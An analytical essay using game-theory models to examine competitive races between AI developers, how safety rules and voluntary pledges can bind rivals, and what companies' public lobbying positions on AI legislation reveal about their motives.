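Suppose AGI is worth 50 to whoever deploys it first, deployment costs 10, the chance that it is safe is 80 per cent, and each player loses 200 in a disaster. The first to deploy has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 200 − 10 = −10. The other player gets no prize but still suffers from any disaster, so its expected payoff is −0.2 × 200 = −40. Deploying first brings an expected loss, but a player who is sure that the rival is about to deploy would lose more by waiting.

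The expected loss from disaster, 40, appears in both sums, so it doesn't affect the difference between them. If a disaster caused a loss of 400 instead, the payoffs would be −50 and −80, and going first would still be better by 30. Tan calls this the cancellation effect. A player who expects to be beaten will deploy if the prize exceeds 12.5, but deployment has a positive expected payoff only if the prize exceeds 62.5. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". If the loss from a disaster is 400, the region extends to 112.5.

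Tan concludes that a "warning shot", a serious but survivable accident, would not stop the race on its own. Players might revise their estimate of what a disaster would cost, but that cost cancels out when they compare going first with letting a rival go first. An accident could even speed up the race if each player trusts its own precautions more than its rival's. If a player thinks its own system is 80 per cent likely to be safe and its rival's only 70 per cent, the advantage of going first rises from 50 to 70 when the cost of a disaster rises from 200 to 400, so greater fear of disaster gives it more reason to race. Tan reads public statements by Amodei, Altman and Musk as examples of this reasoning.

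The conclusion about warning shots depends on what people learn from the accident. If they learn that safe deployment is less likely than they had thought, the prize is worth less to whoever goes first. In the example, the advantage of going first is 30 when both players think the chance of safety is 80 per cent and 15 when they think it is 50 per cent, and there is none at 20 per cent. Tan acknowledges that an accident could also persuade governments to change the payoffs.

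A more basic limitation is that Tan compares only going first with going second. If neither player deployed, each would get 0, which is better than −10, so mutual waiting would be stable if each player were confident that the other was waiting too. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that the rival will not wait, whereas in RAND's model of two states the players choose before the race begins. The cancellation effect explains why fear of disaster does not make a player stop when its rival will not, but it explains little about whether two players might stop together.

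### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Whether fear of disaster can keep firms from racing depends on how much they have to lose. Suppose two firms compete for a prize of 100 and each chooses to go slowly or race. Each has an even chance of winning if they go at the same speed, and a lone racer wins 90 per cent of the time. The risk of disaster is 5 per cent if both go slowly, 20 per cent if one races and 25 per cent if both do. If there is a disaster, neither firm gets the prize and each loses L. A lone racer's expected payoff is 0.8 × 0.9 × 100 − 0.2L, or 72 − 0.2L.

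| A firm's payoff when | L = 100 | L = 250 |
|---|---|---|
| Both go slowly | 42.5 | 35 |
| It races alone | 52 | 22 |
| It goes slowly alone | −12 | −42 |
| Both race | 12.5 | −25 |

When L is 100, this is a prisoner's dilemma. A developer does better by racing whether its rival goes slow (52 rather than 42.5) or races (12.5 rather than −12).

When L is 250, a firm does better by matching its rival. If the rival goes slowly, the firm's expected payoff is 35 from going slowly and 22 from racing. If the rival races, its expected payoff is −42 from going slowly and −25 from racing. This is a stag hunt, in which mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria. If both firms race, each expects to lose 25, but neither can do better by slowing down alone.

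The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt when L passes about 163. When L passes 590, racing alone adds so much danger that a firm should go slowly whatever its rival does. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* finds the same pattern in a race that unfolds over time. Racing is the only equilibrium when the danger is low enough, restraint and racing can both be equilibria when it is moderate, and mutual racing cannot last when it is high. In that model, faster progress in safety research also makes restraint easier to sustain.

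Mutual racing persists up to such a high L because of something close to Tan's cancellation effect. Once the rival is racing, the risk is already 20 per cent, and joining in raises it by only five percentage points. If joining in added no risk, racing would be the best response to a racing rival however bad the disaster.

Calling the AI race a prisoner's dilemma is a claim about these quantities, although writers seldom state it numerically. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that AI development meets the conditions under which universal acceleration is the only equilibrium, even though everyone would prefer restraint. It acknowledges that under weaker conditions acceleration would be one equilibrium among several. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) attributes the prisoner's dilemma view to those who favour racing, and rejects it. It argues mainly that they underestimate the danger,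 exaggerate what the winner gains and overlook the alternatives. In the example, correcting the first error would raise the risk or L, and correcting the second would shrink the prize. Either change could turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

Even in a stag hunt, the firms may fail to coordinate on going slowly. When L is 250, going slowly is worthwhile only if a firm thinks its rival is at least 57 per cent likely to do the same. The required probability is about 95 per cent when L is 170, just above the boundary, but only 8 per cent when L is 500. If the firms fail to coordinate, they do worse in the table's stag hunt than in its prisoner's dilemma (−25 instead of 12.5), because the same danger that makes restraint possible also makes racing more harmful.

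Both firms expect to lose from mutual racing once L exceeds 150, but they are still in a prisoner's dilemma when L is between 150 and 163. An expected loss from racing therefore does not show which game the firms are in.

### What being first is worth

If a lone racer won 70 per cent of the time instead of 90, its payoff with L = 100 would be 36, less than the 42.5 it would get from joint restraint. The prisoner's dilemma would then become a stag hunt. This change happens when the lone racer's chance of winning falls below about 78 per cent.

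*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) gives several reasons to expect a large advantage from being first. An early product attracts users whose prompts and corrections help to improve the next version. A lab with better models can use them to speed up its own research. Customers whose AI agents have learnt their habits find it hard to switch. But these arguments don't show that the winner takes everything, which is what Tan assumes. A follower may keep a profitable share of the market, and the larger that share, the less each firm loses by coming second. In Tan's example, the loser would have to receive 44 per cent of the prize before the rivals became as cautious as someone who counted both firms' losses.

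Gan estimates how much competition for the prize speeds up three labs during the takeoff, the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The labs finish in 18 months when they race and in 69 months under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff. The estimated probability of catastrophe is 75 per cent in the race and 4.1 per cent under the rule.

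Gan separates two reasons why competing labs move faster than they would jointly choose. Each lab bears only part of the danger that its speed adds, and each wants to be first. Labs that were impatient and ignored the harm to others, but had no prize to compete for, would accept another month's delay if it lowered the cumulative hazard (roughly the sum of the monthly risks of catastrophe) by at least 0.0075. Racing labs require a reduction of about 0.083, eleven times as much, so the race to be first accounts for most of the pressure to move fast. Without that race, the gap in the probability of catastrophe between competing labs and labs that choose jointly would shrink by more than nine-tenths.

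These figures illustrate a scenario, and part of the result comes from how Gan set up the model. Gan set how strongly labs respond to the chance of winning so that they would spend half their computing power on research, as the scenario assumes, rather than measuring it in real labs. No value achieves this if the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months. The share of the gap that the contest explains also depends on the order of the calculation. Averaged over both orders, it is 65 per cent, or 44 per cent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75.

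A more robust implication is that doing more safety research doesn't remove the incentive to hurry. If every lab in Gan's model had to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety research, five times the usual share, the risk would fall only from 75 to 53.6 per cent. If instead every lab had to publish its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to the pace they would jointly choose. Real open releases fall well short of this because they come late and labs keep part of their research secret.

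There is also some experimental evidence that people respond to their position in a race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and that participants also responded to their opponent's last move. In the game, as described in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), an unsafe choice moves a player forward 1.5 steps and a safe one 1 step. The race lasts at least five rounds, then has a 20 per cent chance of ending after each. Unsafe choices increase a player's risk of losing all their winnings at the end. Only that player bears the risk, so the experiment tests the pressure to catch up but not the effect of a shared catastrophe.

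### Who bears the disaster, and who believes in it

The incentive to race depends on whether a disaster harms every firm. Suppose L is 250 but a disaster caused by a lone racer harms only that racer. A firm that held back while its rival raced would then get 8 instead of −42, compared with −25 if it raced too. Going slowly would be its best choice whatever the rival did. Ordinary product failures often harm only the company responsible. If one company's chatbot gives dangerous advice, its competitors may gain customers. The race models apply to harms that spread, such as a loss of control over AI or an accident that destroys confidence in the whole industry.

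When harm is limited and a firm can withdraw its product, competition can also make companies too slow. In Choi and colleagues' model, two firms choose between deploying an uncertain technology now and testing it privately first. If their systems are similar, each can learn from the other's experience, so both may wait for the other to deploy first. As the probability that the technology is unsafe rises, the firms go from deploying earlier than would maximise their joint profits to deploying later. At still higher probabilities, they wait whether they compete or cooperate.

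L measures only what the firm would lose. A disaster that cost society 100,000 would influence a profit-maximising company no more than one that cost 100, if 100 was all the company had. People outside the industry would also suffer, so even the speed the firms would choose together may be too fast for everyone else. The people who run AI companies may care about more than the company's losses, since a catastrophe would harm them and their families too. That would raise L, and perhaps turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, but only if those people control the decision and their rivals know how they feel.

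One unconcerned firm can be enough to prevent restraint. Suppose A believes L is 250 and B believes it is 100. B races whatever A does. A knows this and races too, since it prefers −25 to −42. Polborn reaches a similar result with any number of players. They all end up with equally loose restrictions, and the player that most wants to win determines how loose those restrictions can be. The others either match its risks or become less competitive without making anyone safer.

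Firms that agree about the general danger can also each believe that they are more careful than their rival. Suppose L is 250 and each firm thinks the risk would be 10 per cent, not 20, if it raced alone. It then expects 0.9 × 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 250 = 56 from racing alone, compared with 35 from joint restraint. Each therefore has a reason to break an agreement that both would have kept if they had judged their own precautions as sceptically as their rival's. If both act on this belief and both are wrong, each gets −25.

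## Rules as a way for firms to bind one another

A firm in such a race can gain from a rule that restricts it, provided the rule also restricts its rivals. The firm may gain even if its sales do not rise and it faces as many competitors as before, because the rule lets it follow a policy that would put it too far behind its rivals if it acted alone.

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, argued that people can benefit from giving up some of their freedom. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows it. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. A seller who sees the bet knows the buyer won't go higher, and has to take $16,000 or lose the sale.

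That buyer binds himself at the seller's expense, but the power to bind oneself can also help both sides of a deal. Schelling noted that textbooks list the "right" to be sued among the legal privileges of corporations. Few people would lend money to a company they could not sue, so being open to lawsuits lets the company make promises that others will rely on.

People who can't bind themselves individually would sometimes welcome a rule that bound them all. Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, gives the example of ice hockey, where most players went without helmets even after a blow from a stick injured the brain of Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins. Many believed a helmet would put them at a disadvantage, and others feared ridicule. One player admitted it was foolish not to wear one, but said he didn't because the others didn't. "If the league made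 us do it, though, we'd all wear them", he added. According to Taipei Times (2005), players almost always favoured making helmets compulsory when they voted in secret.

### A fine for racing

In the basic game between firms A and B, each gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a lone racer gets 5 and its rival gets 0. If the government fines racers more than 2 and catches every one, both firms hold back, nobody pays, and each firm's payoff rises from 1 to 3. Each would support the rule even if inspections and paperwork cost it 1.5. Bueno de Mesquita, quoted by UChicago Harris, similarly says that AI companies may support common constraints because these reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety.

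A smaller fine can leave the firms worse off. With a fine of 0.5, both firms still race, and each ends up 0.5 poorer. With a fine of 1.5, a firm does better by racing if its rival holds back (3.5 rather than 3), but by holding back if its rival races (0 rather than −0.5). The likely outcome is that one firm races, pays the fine and still gets 3.5, while the other holds back and gets 0, which is less than it had without any rule. A firm that fears ending up with 0 has good reason to oppose a weak penalty and support a severe one. If the game were a stag hunt in which a lone racer got only 2, any fine above 1 would make both hold back.

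A's payoff also depends on whom the rule binds. A gets 5 if the fine applies only to B, 3 if it applies to both, 1 if there is no fine, and 0 if it applies only to A. A would therefore support a rule that binds both firms and oppose one that binds only itself, but it would most like a rule that binds only B.

Anthropic's safety policy now makes this distinction. The company used to commit to reducing the risks from its models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the safeguards that the company plans to adopt whatever others do from more ambitious ones that it recommends for the whole industry. The company says that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", because if one developer paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. When it announced the change in February, Anthropic (2026) added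 that some of the safeguards might be impossible without collective action. It gave the example of security against the most capable state hackers, which would probably require help from national security agencies.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that some of these recommendations were unilateral commitments in the old policy. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes the change as abandoning many of those commitments. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, replies in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. But because Anthropic was free to revise the policy, rivals could not have relied on it to bind Anthropic.

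### How a safety floor can raise both firms' profits

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) show in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* that a safety rule can make every firm it binds richer. In their model, a developer builds a general-purpose AI system and brings it to safety level β₀. A specialist, such as a firm that adapts the system for hospitals, then raises safety to a final level, β₁. In the simplest version, safer products bring in more revenue, which the firms share, and each firm pays for its own contribution to safety. The cost rises with the square of the contribution, so doubling a contribution quadruples its cost.

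With all the parameters set to 1 and revenue shared equally, the profits are:

Developer: β₁/2 − β₀²

Specialist: β₁/2 − (β₁ − β₀)²

A firm that adds a little more safety pays the whole cost but receives only half of the extra revenue. It therefore stops at a contribution of 0.25, where the cost of adding slightly more equals its share of the extra revenue. Final safety is 0.50, and each firm earns 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875. If each contributed 0.5 instead, final safety would be 1.0 and each would earn 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25.

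Suppose the firms agree to contribute 0.5 each, but nothing enforces the agreement. The developer goes first and contributes 0.5. The specialist does better by contributing only 0.25, which brings final safety to 0.75. The specialist then earns 0.3125, while the developer earns 0.125, less than it would have earned with no agreement. A developer that expects this will not contribute 0.5.

A regulator can solve the problem by requiring safety of at least 0.5 from the developer and 1.0 in the final product. The specialist can no longer cut its contribution, so the developer can make its own without that risk, and each earns 0.25. Each firm would pay up to 0.0625 for this rule. Laufer and colleagues prove that, for any revenue split that gives both firms a share, a regulator can raise both firms' profits by requiring each to increase safety by a suitable small amount above its unregulated level.

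A weak rule on the specialist alone can instead reduce safety. Suppose the regulator requires a final level of 0.45, below the 0.50 that the firms reach without regulation. Without the rule, the developer contributes because the specialist alone would add only 0.25. Under the rule, the specialist has to reach 0.45 even if the developer contributes nothing, so the developer stops investing. The developer earns 0.225, the specialist earns 0.0225, and safety falls from 0.50 to 0.45. With equal shares, any required level between 0.375 and 0.5 reduces safety in this way.

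A strict rule on the specialist alone improves safety, but the developer takes the gains. If the final product must reach a safety level of 1.0 and the developer has no minimum of its own to meet, the developer contributes about 0.29, just enough to keep the specialist from giving up.

| Rule | Developer contributes | Final safety | Developer earns | Specialist earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
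| 0.5 for the developer, 1.0 for the product | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.45 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.0225 |
| 1.0 for the specialist only | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |

These figures assume equal revenue shares. In the full model, the firms bargain over their shares once they know the rule, which can change who gains. Still, the table gives reason to be suspicious when the developer of a general-purpose model proposes regulating only the companies that apply it, because such a rule can raise the developer's profit whether or not it makes the product safer.

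The firms also support safety only up to a point. If the regulator keeps raising the floors and each firm does half the work, their profits peak at a final safety level of 1.0. Above 1.5 they earn less than they would without regulation, so they would oppose the rule even if the public needed a level of 2.

Laufer and colleagues suggest that their result may help explain why companies openly call for regulation. It fits a developer and its business customers better than it fits OpenAI and Anthropic. The two firms in the model are partners, and both earn more when either of them makes the product safer. Rivals compete for the same lead, so when one holds back, the other gains an advantage. The result therefore applies to rivals only by analogy, in that there may also be an agreement that would benefit both of them but that one would later break. Whether a rule would benefit them depends on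 the payoffs of the race.

### Pledges that firms are free to refuse

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, do model rivals. Two firms race for a prize of 10,000, which takes an average of 100 rounds to win if they work safely. Unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast and saves a safety cost of 1 per round. The firms also share an income of 4 per round, and the faster firm gets more of it. But a firm that works unsafely may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has gained. Their formulas give these average payoffs per round:

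| A firm's payoff when the risk of disaster is | 20% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both work safely | 51 | 51 | 51 |
| Both work unsafely | 61.6 | 38.5 | 7.7 |
| It works unsafely and its rival safely | 121.9 | 76.2 | 15.2 |
| It works safely and its rival unsafely | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

At a risk of 50 per cent, this is a prisoner's dilemma, and a rule against unsafe work would make both firms better off. At 20 per cent, both firms do better by accepting the risk, because the extra speed is worth more to them than the expected loss. A regulator who punished all unsafe work would then cut their payoffs from 61.6 to 51. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation, and with these numbers it can happen when the risk is below about a third. Above about 78 per cent, safe work tends to prevail without sanctions.

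A regulator could target the sanctions if it knew the risk, but the risk of a new technology is often unclear until people are already using it. Han and colleagues therefore let the firms decide whether to be bound. Before the race, each can pledge to work safely, and the pledge takes effect only if both make it. If a firm then breaks its pledge, either its rival or an outside institution slows it down. Nobody punishes a firm that refuses to pledge, but a rival that was willing to pledge will then work unsafely too.

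The table shows why firms would choose well under this arrangement. At a risk of 50 per cent, a firm that refuses to pledge gets 38.5, while two firms that keep their pledges get 51 each, less a small deduction for making them. At 20 per cent, refusing brings 61.6, so the firms stay out and nobody forces them to slow down. The pledges need an effective penalty, because some players make the pledge and break it if punishing a cheat slows the punisher as much as the cheat. The White House Accord of September 2026 sets no penalties, so it lacks the scheme's deterrent against breaking pledges.

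The argument for letting firms refuse is much weaker for the dangers that AI developers warn about. In the model, a disaster harms only the firm that took the risk. If it also harmed the rival and the public, racing at a risk of 20 per cent could be worse for everyone, and punishing all unsafe work would not be over-regulation. The model's players also learn from one another's disasters, because they copy those who do better. Firms can't learn this way from a catastrophe that ends the race for everyone.

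### Telling this motive from private advantage

A firm that wants rules so it can escape a race may publish much the same statements as one that wants them to exclude competitors, but the two will probably disagree about what the rules should contain.

| | A firm that wants to end the race | A firm that wants protection from competitors |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Accepts exemptions for firms far from the frontier, but wants the rule to apply once they get close | Wants small firms covered, or a threshold that they will soon cross |
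| Burden on the leader | May accept a rule that costs it some of its lead | Opposes such a rule while it is ahead |
| Audits and penalties | Wants them to be strong enough to deter every firm, including itself | Wants requirements that are costly for newcomers, with lenient enforcement against itself |
| Support when behind | May accept a rule that keeps it behind | Supports limits on the leader, but not on its own attempt to catch up |

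Support for audits and penalties is probably the best test of a firm's motives. A firm that wants to end the race gains nothing from a rule its rivals can break, whereas one that wants only to keep out newcomers doesn't need inspectors in its own offices. In the basic game, even a fine of 1.5 could leave the firm that wants to end the race worse off. Anthropic's requests fit a firm of that kind. It insists that any pause be verifiable, and it recommends in its policy that third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. Asking for audits is weaker evidence if, as Karpf objects, the firm already carries them out. A firm would give stronger evidence by accepting inspectors it could not choose, and penalties for things it might be tempted to do.

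Anthropic's support for exempting smaller developers from regulation is evidence that it does not want to shut out start-ups. But a firm could oppose such an exemption without wanting to shut them out. An exempt small company with a very capable model could take the lead while everyone else held back, so even a firm that wanted only to end the race would oppose exempting it.

Anthropic also says that if it had a clear lead, with a highly capable model that no competitor was about to match, it would delay development until it could make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe was contained. The delay would end if Anthropic came to believe its lead was no longer significant. The company is offering to give up part of its lead, which is a real sacrifice, but not to fall behind. A binding rule that let others overtake it would require more than it has offered.

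A firm's interest in a rule depends on its position in the race. A company in second place may support a limit on the leader because it fears a catastrophe or because it wants to catch up. Its support is stronger evidence of fear if the limit would keep it in second place, or if it still supports the limit after taking the lead. A leader's opposition, however, does not prove that it cares only about profit. Suppose the leader expects a payoff of 3.5 from racing, because it will probably win, and 3 from joint restraint, and both figures already include its own share of the danger. It would still reject the rule.

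Several familiar behaviours fit both motives. Either firm would warn that AI is dangerous, prefer a law to a voluntary pledge, want the rule to cover close competitors, and keep racing until it did. Either would resist a rule that bound only itself, or one so strict that it did the firm more harm than good. Altman's remark to reporters, quoted by Axios, that pacing AI is "in everyone's interest" also fits both motives.

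### Why a firm can have both motives

Economists have long known that competitors can use the law to bind one another. Schelling notes that the few large firms in an industry may lobby for a "fair-trade" law when they cannot bind themselves directly. Such laws let manufacturers set minimum retail prices, which gave firms a way to stop undercutting each other but meant that customers paid more. Firms that use regulation to restrain one another are therefore not necessarily serving the public. A slowdown in AI development might both protect the public from a catastrophe and spare the firms some costly competition.

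A firm can also support a rule while lobbying to change its details. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, floors on both firms raise the developer's profit from 0.1875 to 0.25, but a strict floor on the specialist alone raises it to 0.41. If the developer supported regulation but tried to remove its own obligations, it would be seeking higher profit in both cases.

Suppose a rule is worth 2 to an AI company because it ends the race and another 1 because it keeps out a newcomer. If complying costs 1.5, the company gains 1.5 overall. It will lobby against an exemption for the newcomer, which would reduce that gain to 0.5, but it will still support the rule if the exemption passes. If complying costs 2.5, the exemption turns a gain of 0.5 into a loss of 0.5, and the company withdraws its support. An observer might conclude that the company wanted only to exclude the newcomer, although ending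 the race was worth twice as much to it.

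## Why developers resist rules, and what their lobbying record shows

A company may lobby against a rule to protect its profits, or because it fears falling behind competitors, doubts the danger, or distrusts the officials who would apply the rule. Companies with different reasons object to different clauses, so the changes a company asks for are better evidence of its reasons than its general support for regulation.

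### Companies that lose when the race ends

Ending a race can benefit developers as a group and still leave a follower worse off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that racing carries a 10 per cent risk of a disaster in which nobody wins and each firm loses 50. If there is no disaster, the leader has a 70 per cent chance of winning a prize of 100 and the follower has a 30 per cent chance. Racing is then worth 58 to the leader and 22 to the follower. A pause removes the danger but divides the 100 according to current market shares, with 90 going to the leader and 10 to the follower, so the leader gains 32 compared with racing and the follower loses 12.

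If the rule instead stopped only the leader until the follower caught up, each would get 50. The follower would gain 28 and the leader would lose 8. Both would gain only if the rule left the follower with between 22 and 42 per cent of the market.

Elon Musk signed the Future of Life Institute's call for a pause in March 2023, the same month he incorporated his own AI company, xAI. A pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4 would have stopped OpenAI from training a stronger model and left xAI free to catch up. But Musk had been warning about AI for years, so the timing is weak evidence that he signed to help xAI.

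A follower may also worry that the leaders will write the rules around their own technology. Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, argues that the first firms in a market also gain political power first and can use it to obtain standards that favour their technical approach. Later entrants then copy that approach so that nobody can turn the rules against them, and other approaches go unexplored.

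Liability could be a bigger problem for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Suppose 1,000 companies use a model, each has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing harm worth 100, and the developer is liable. The developer's expected damages are 100. A developer that sells access can add 0.1 to each customer's price and cut off a customer who misuses the model. A developer that gives the model away can do neither, so a liability rule that a seller could tolerate could ruin it. In 2024 Meta, which was then releasing its models openly, objected that a California safety bill would discourage open releases.

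Chip sellers profit from the race between AI developers. If two developers each buy 30 units of chips when they race and 10 when they hold back, ending the race cuts their supplier's sales from 60 units to 20, even if both developers are better off. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, has mostly fought limits on where it can sell. In January 2025 it called the Biden administration's plan to ration chip exports "misguided". Later that year it opposed the GAIN AI Act, a bill to make chipmakers serve American buyers before Chinese ones, and argued against building kill switches into chips. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supports three bills to tighten controls on chips, according to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Both companies' positions suit their business interests, since Nvidia sells chips and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers that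 want to buy them.

An investor's interest in a rule depends on how it affects all the companies in its portfolio. If a rule is worth 5 to one frontier developer and costs each of 20 start-ups 0.5, a venture capital firm with equal stakes in all of them will oppose it, because the start-ups lose 10 in total. Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI and many smaller AI companies, campaigned against the California bill in 2024.

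### Companies that doubt the danger

A developer that thinks the danger is small expects to gain little from joint restraint. In the earlier example, two firms compete for a prize of 100 and each lose 100 in a disaster. The risk of disaster is 25 per cent if both race and 5 per cent if both go slowly, so joint restraint raises each firm's expected payoff by 30. A firm that thinks both risks are a tenth as large expects to gain only 3, so it will oppose any rule whose burden exceeds that gain.

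Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, repeatedly dismissed warnings that AI could destroy humanity. His view suited a company that released open models. Outsiders can't tell whether the company's interests influenced his view, because a sincere sceptic would oppose the same rules as a company that wants to avoid costs.

### Overlapping state laws

American developers also complain about having to obey many state laws. Suppose it costs 40 to test a model and 2 to report the results to a government. A developer pays 60 if ten states require the same tests, and 420 if each requires different ones. If a single federal law replaced the state laws, the developer would pay 42, saving 18 in the first case and 378 in the second.

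Lawyers call this replacement *pre-emption*. A company worried only about duplication should accept a federal law as strict as the state laws it replaces. A company that asks for pre-emption with a weaker federal law, or none, is seeking lighter rules as well as simpler ones. The complaint about duplication is weaker when states copy one another. Governor Kathy Hochul had New York's AI safety bill brought closer to California's law before she signed it in December 2025.

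### Promises a government cannot make

Governments also have a commitment problem. A legislature that passes a mild rule cannot stop a later legislature from tightening it or guarantee that officials will apply it fairly. A developer may therefore resist a rule it would accept if it were sure how the government would use it.

Suppose a rule that lets officials block dangerous models is worth 2 to a developer because it restrains everyone in the race. If the developer would lose 12 from misuse of that power, and the chance of misuse is 25 per cent, its expected loss is 3, so it opposes the rule. If requiring officials to go to court first reduced the chance of misuse to 10 per cent, the expected loss would fall to 1.2 and the developer would support the rule. But courts can also delay justified orders, and if those delays reduced the rule's value to 1, the developer would oppose it again.

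Anthropic's experience in June 2026 gives developers some reason to worry. On 2 June President Trump signed an order under which developers could let the government vet the most advanced models for up to a month before release. Ten days later, the government told Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said the directive did not specify the national security concerns behind it, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026).

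The directive covered foreigners "whether inside or outside the United States", and Anthropic shut off both models for all customers to make sure it complied (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised developers to consider whether they needed controls to check their users' nationality (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*). The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026).

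The government may have had good reasons for the directive. But the voluntary scheme did not protect Anthropic from a compulsory order, and the company lost the use of its best products for 18 days. Anthropic responded that it wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon raises the question of impartiality more directly. The company sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under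 a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But in September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

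Opposing new rules would not have protected Anthropic in either case, because the government used powers it already had. A new law would reduce the danger only if it replaced or restricted those powers. In the example, if there is already a 25 per cent chance that officials will misuse export controls, a law that replaced those controls with a court process would be worth 3.8 to the developer: 2 from ending the race and 1.8 from the lower risk of misuse. If the law left the old powers in place, it would be worth only 0.8.

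Policymakers have the opposite worry, that rules will become too weak. In Callander's account, they can learn what rules AI needs only as people use it, but the industry gains political power as it grows. By the time policymakers know which rules are needed, the industry may be too powerful for them to impose those rules. Callander suggests giving authority early to an independent agency, partly shielded from political pressure. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against a central regulator, partly because frontier companies could gain great influence over the regulatory system. It also argues that such an agency is ill-suited to weighing AI's benefits against the disruption it causes, which is a political task.

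Voters also give developers a reason to doubt that AI-friendly rules will last. *When the Middle Class Undermines Progress* (Denisenko and Sonin, 2026) models voters who fear that AI will disrupt their jobs. In the model, uncertainty about who will lose can stop AI-friendly reforms from passing, but detailed information can also reduce support for them. Limited trials of new rules therefore meet resistance, because what people learn from them can break up the coalition supporting the reforms. The model covers voters, not firms, so it does not explain why one company supports a bill and another opposes it.

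### Public positions

The table shows the positions that companies and investors took in public.

| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | Asked for changes, then gave cautious approval | Opposed | Meta, Google and Andreessen Horowitz opposed; Musk supported |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) | Signed | Signed | Meta refused; xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security |
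| California's SB 53 (2025) | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Andreessen Horowitz criticised |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | Took no position at first, then expressed support | Expressed support once signed | Investors' political network campaigned against its author |
| Proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws (2025) | Opposed | Had asked for relief from state laws | Lobbyists for Meta, Google, Amazon and Microsoft supported |

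SB 1047 applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write safety plans, submit to audits and be able to shut their models down. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower law that requires large developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents. The RAISE Act is broadly similar to SB 53.

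In *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*, the AI Now Institute, which campaigns for tighter rules, contrasts the industry's earlier support for oversight with its resistance to SB 1047. Altman told the US Senate in May 2023 that a new agency should license the most capable models. In August 2024 OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that SB 1047 would slow innovation and that the federal government should set the rules. The two positions are compatible if OpenAI wanted a federal licence and no state law, but no federal licensing law was close to passing, so in practice OpenAI was opposing the only binding rule available.

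### The changes they asked for

OpenAI was also more favourable to the EU's AI Act in public than in its private lobbying. In June 2023, while Altman was calling for regulation around the world, Billy Perrigo reported in Time that OpenAI had urged EU officials in 2022 not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk in themselves. The final law set separate duties for providers of such systems.

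The French developer Mistral also pressed for lighter rules in late 2023. It had two of the reasons for resistance described above, since it trailed the leading developers and released open-weight models. The French, German and Italian governments supported its position and proposed codes of conduct instead of binding duties for the most general models.

Anthropic asked California's lawmakers to drop a proposed state agency from SB 1047 and focus on punishing developers whose poor precautions led to a catastrophe, instead of enforcing particular precautions beforehand. Lawmakers removed the agency and narrowed the state's power to sue developers that had not yet caused harm. Amodei then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though he was not certain.

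Anthropic had a reason for this beyond saving money. Amodei argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly how the risks would appear or how best to test for them, so detailed rules could have created pointless work and missed the real dangers. But however large the catastrophe, a penalty imposed afterwards cannot cost a company more than it has. A developer that wanted the law to restrain its rivals before a catastrophe would have had reason to keep the earlier enforcement powers.

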